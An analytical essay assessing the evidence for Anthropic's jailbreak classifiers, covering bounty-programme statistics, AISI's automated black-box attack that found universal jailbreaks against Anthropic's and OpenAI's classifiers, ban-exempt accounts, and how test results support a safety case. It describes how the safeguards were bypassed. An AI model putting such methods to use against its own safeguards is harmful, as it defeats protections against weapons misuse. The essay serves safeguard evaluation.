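For the exchange classifier, k was 2. If μ were 0.24, a test would produce two or more only 2.5% of the time, so 0.24 is the lower limit. If μ were 7.22, a test would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 7.22 is the upper limit. Dividing by 226 gives limits of 0.001 and 0.032 per thousand queries. The same calculation for 13 vulnerabilities gives limits of 6.9 and 22.2, or 0.010 and 0.032 per thousand.

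Anthropic announced that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half", and the measured rate fell by 53%. The counts alone do not establish an improvement, however, because the interval for the exchange classifier contains the whole interval for the old design, apart from rounding at the upper end.

Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. The two tests found 15 vulnerabilities in total, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the designs were equally weak, it would have had 3.7 of the 15 on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. Under the same assumption, the production version would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. If the true rates were those measured for the old filters and the exchange classifier, Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.2 million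 queries on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old one, they would do this well or better only 4% or 5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, though the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

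All these calculations treat queries as independent, but they are not. One participant may send thousands of variations on one idea, and someone who finds a weakness may report several attacks that use it, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The number of queries also depends partly on the filter, because Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users it refused more than 5% of the time. A filter that refuses more may bring more users into the count, which lowers its measured rate.

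The tests differed in other ways too. Before testing the two-stage and production versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, stopped deducting queries from participants' credits and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides. Most of these changes help attackers, so a low rate despite them counts in favour of the newer designs. The new questions could have made the test easier or harder, since difficulty varied widely between questions in the January 2025 test, where four reports succeeded on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

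Better evidence for the exchange classifier is its design, which addresses a weakness that attackers had used. An engineer could reasonably prefer the classifier for that reason and still decline to say how much it reduced the risk.

The time needed to find an attack is even less useful. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any design. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally difficult. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing. The times are also the participants' own estimates.

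The efficiency gains are much better established. The production version's computing overhead is 3.5% of the old design's. Its refusal rate changed less than Anthropic's figures suggest. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 0.38% was the 2025 version's rate. The old design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that rate is about 32%. The two-stage version refused less than the production version, at 0.036%.

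### Bounty hunters and experts

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production version in 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. A universal jailbreak gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants had found four for the old design in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none 32% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one in about 580 hours of similar work.

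The test record of the two-stage version is more informative. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents it as the new production-grade system and claims that more than 560,000 queries demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks, because no attack answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. A footnote in the later version of the paper adds that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore showed only that the programme's participants, using the methods they chose, had not found a universal jailbreak.

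The standard for a successful attack also changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack on the two-stage version answered every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. For the production version, they report that no attack answered every question in even half that detail, which is a stronger result. Readers could easily take the two results to be the same because both are described as "no universal jailbreak".

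Bounty programmes attract people with varied backgrounds, who try things the developer has not thought of. But they pay for success, so they mostly measure what people will attempt at that price. Suppose someone expects to need 100 hours, the time reported for the only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier, and thinks he has a 5% chance of winning the full $35,000. Leaving aside rewards for partial success, his expected pay would be $17.50 an hour. Many skilled people would decline, but an attacker who wants the forbidden information may value it at much more than the prize.

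The total number of hours can also hide how little time each person spent. In the public challenge, 339 people spent 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 hours each, whereas the four universal jailbreaks found against the old design took an average of 27 hours. A thousand people who each try for three hours may all give up before reaching an attack that one person would find in a week. A test report should therefore give the distribution of hours per person as well as the total.

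Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organizations for attacking various versions of the safeguard, but they report no separate expert results for the production version. Their evidence for that version comes from the same kind of bounty programme that had missed the universal jailbreaks in its predecessor.

### The automated attack of February 2026

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack received was whether each query was flagged, and it took about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard.

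*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on 27 November 2025 against the biological-weapons classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four days later, Anthropic began a trial of the production version of a new system on live traffic. The new system judged queries during the trial but didn't yet decide what users saw. The attack therefore probably hit an earlier version, and it doesn't show that the new one is vulnerable. But AISI describes the method as a general algorithm rather than a single trick that a developer can patch, so nobody should assume that the new version resists it until it has been tested.

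The bounty programme does not replace such a test either. The attack used more than three times as many queries as all the participants combined sent to the production version. At the participants' average pace of about 114 queries an hour, one person would need nearly 5,800 hours to send as many as the attack did.

AISI notes that the $330 covers only the queries. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Skilled work is therefore by far the largest cost for the first attacker, but it has to be done only once. Anyone with a copy of a working program would spend much closer to $330. AISI withheld its code, the attack text and some details for this reason, which delays copying but can't prevent it for good.

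AISI also ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the many flags would probably have led to bans, so an attacker would have needed a supply of accounts. This is a substantial protection if Anthropic enforces it well, but it comes from the company's monitoring and not from the classifiers, which did not stop the attack by themselves.

AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, who would struggle to build such a tool. Sharma and colleagues had stated the same purpose a year earlier, before the attack. The attack defeats any claim that the classifiers stop every attacker who can see only the system's decisions, but it leaves a claim about novices without such a tool largely intact. That claim would also fail if someone released a program that novices could use.

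Only part of the attack was automated. That part got past the classifiers, and a person wrote a simple jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. The manual step makes little difference to the classifiers' record, because Davies and colleagues consider the model's refusals much easier to get around.

Anthropic and OpenAI both developed countermeasures after AISI told them about the attack, and AISI was still working with them on tests when it published. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends monitoring for patterns across many queries.

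### The same testers on other developers' models

The method that succeeded against Anthropic's safeguard also succeeded against the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5 in early November 2025, after about 800,000 queries costing $210. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten this classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and that the forbidden answers they produced were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The effort required varied enormously. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described comes from two tests, both concerning biological misuse. A publicly known attack broke the first system, while the second required a new one.

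Davies also reports that among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. On one model, it took about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who has tested a safeguard only against biological misuse therefore has little basis for claims about other kinds of misuse, even on the same model.

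More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public contest, AISI found that a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. So a safeguard's record applies to the developer's next model only if that model has the same defences.

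Expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. Someone who has broken many systems brings years of practice and a stock of tools to seven hours of work, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But a few hours from this team may be better evidence for a claim about skilled attackers than thousands from a crowd. An attack that works proves that the version tested can be broken, however few hours it took.

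A later result is more favourable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests.

### From test results to a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, for why the risk from a system is acceptable. A test record supplies some of that evidence. The developer still has to argue that the testers who failed were at least as dangerous as the real attackers of concern, and that the harm the testers could not cause is the harm that matters.

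In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In it, testers who must have at least the resources and access of novice attackers try to get a set of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. The test produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered as they worked longer at evading the safeguards.

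Such curves contain information that a count of jailbreaks leaves out. Here are three invented testers, each with eight requests:

| Hours spent | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 answered | 0 answered | 2 answered |
| 30 | 1 answered | 0 answered | 3 answered |
| 100 | 8 answered | 1 answered | 3 answered |

A summary that counts only universal jailbreaks would show one in 300 hours, found by tester A. If novices usually give up after 10 hours, tester C is the greater concern, because he got two answers in that time. If they persist for 100 hours, tester A is the greatest concern. With the curves, a developer can state which case the argument depends on, and a critic can dispute it.

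Measured against this guidance, the bounty programmes for the classifiers gave attackers several advantages. Participants included experienced testers, and they received scoring guides or feedback that a real attacker would lack. They had less of an advantage in time, since a novice who seriously wants a weapon may spend months on it, not 26 hours. The published record gives only totals, averages and the times for successful attacks, with no curve for each participant. A safety case would need those curves, or another argument that persistence doesn't help a novice much.

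The case would also have to account for changes to the system. In the worked example, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of the model and its classifiers. This should make the system safer, but each update creates a version that the earlier testers never attacked.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge how effective safeguards are or to compare them across models. It recommends standard robustness reports that include results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. The January 2025 prototype shows why false alarms belong in the report, since its result would look much more useful than it was if the 44% refusal rate were left out.

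### A claim the record supports

"Robust against universal jailbreaks" doesn't identify a system, an attacker or a date. Anthropic's description of the new system as "substantially more robust" has similar gaps and goes beyond what one vulnerability in 198,000 queries can establish. The published evidence supports a longer and narrower statement:

In tests published in January 2026, participants in a bounty programme attacked the probe-and-classifier system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, with API access, sample questions, scoring guides and a top reward of $35,000. No single attack got the model to answer all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attack got answers to more than five and took 30 hours to find. During a month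 of ordinary traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The result does not show that the system would withstand experts with automated tools, who have broken earlier versions.

The claim should also state when the safeguard needs retesting. Anthropic should repeat the test when it applies the safeguard to a different model, because the probe reads one model's internal activity and a new model needs a new probe. It should also retest after changing the classifiers or their thresholds, and after changing the surrounding software, since Sharma and colleagues, and later Cunningham and colleagues, found that software errors can create effective jailbreaks. A new attack that breaks a related version should trigger a retest even if Anthropic has changed nothing. Having the claim expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, would cover improvements in attacks that nobody has announced.

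Under these conditions, the claim became due for a retest on 17 February 2026, when AISI published its automated attack. The claim still accurately describes what happened in the bounty programme. But before using it to describe the system's current strength, Anthropic would have to let skilled testers adapt that attack to the probe and run it against the production version.
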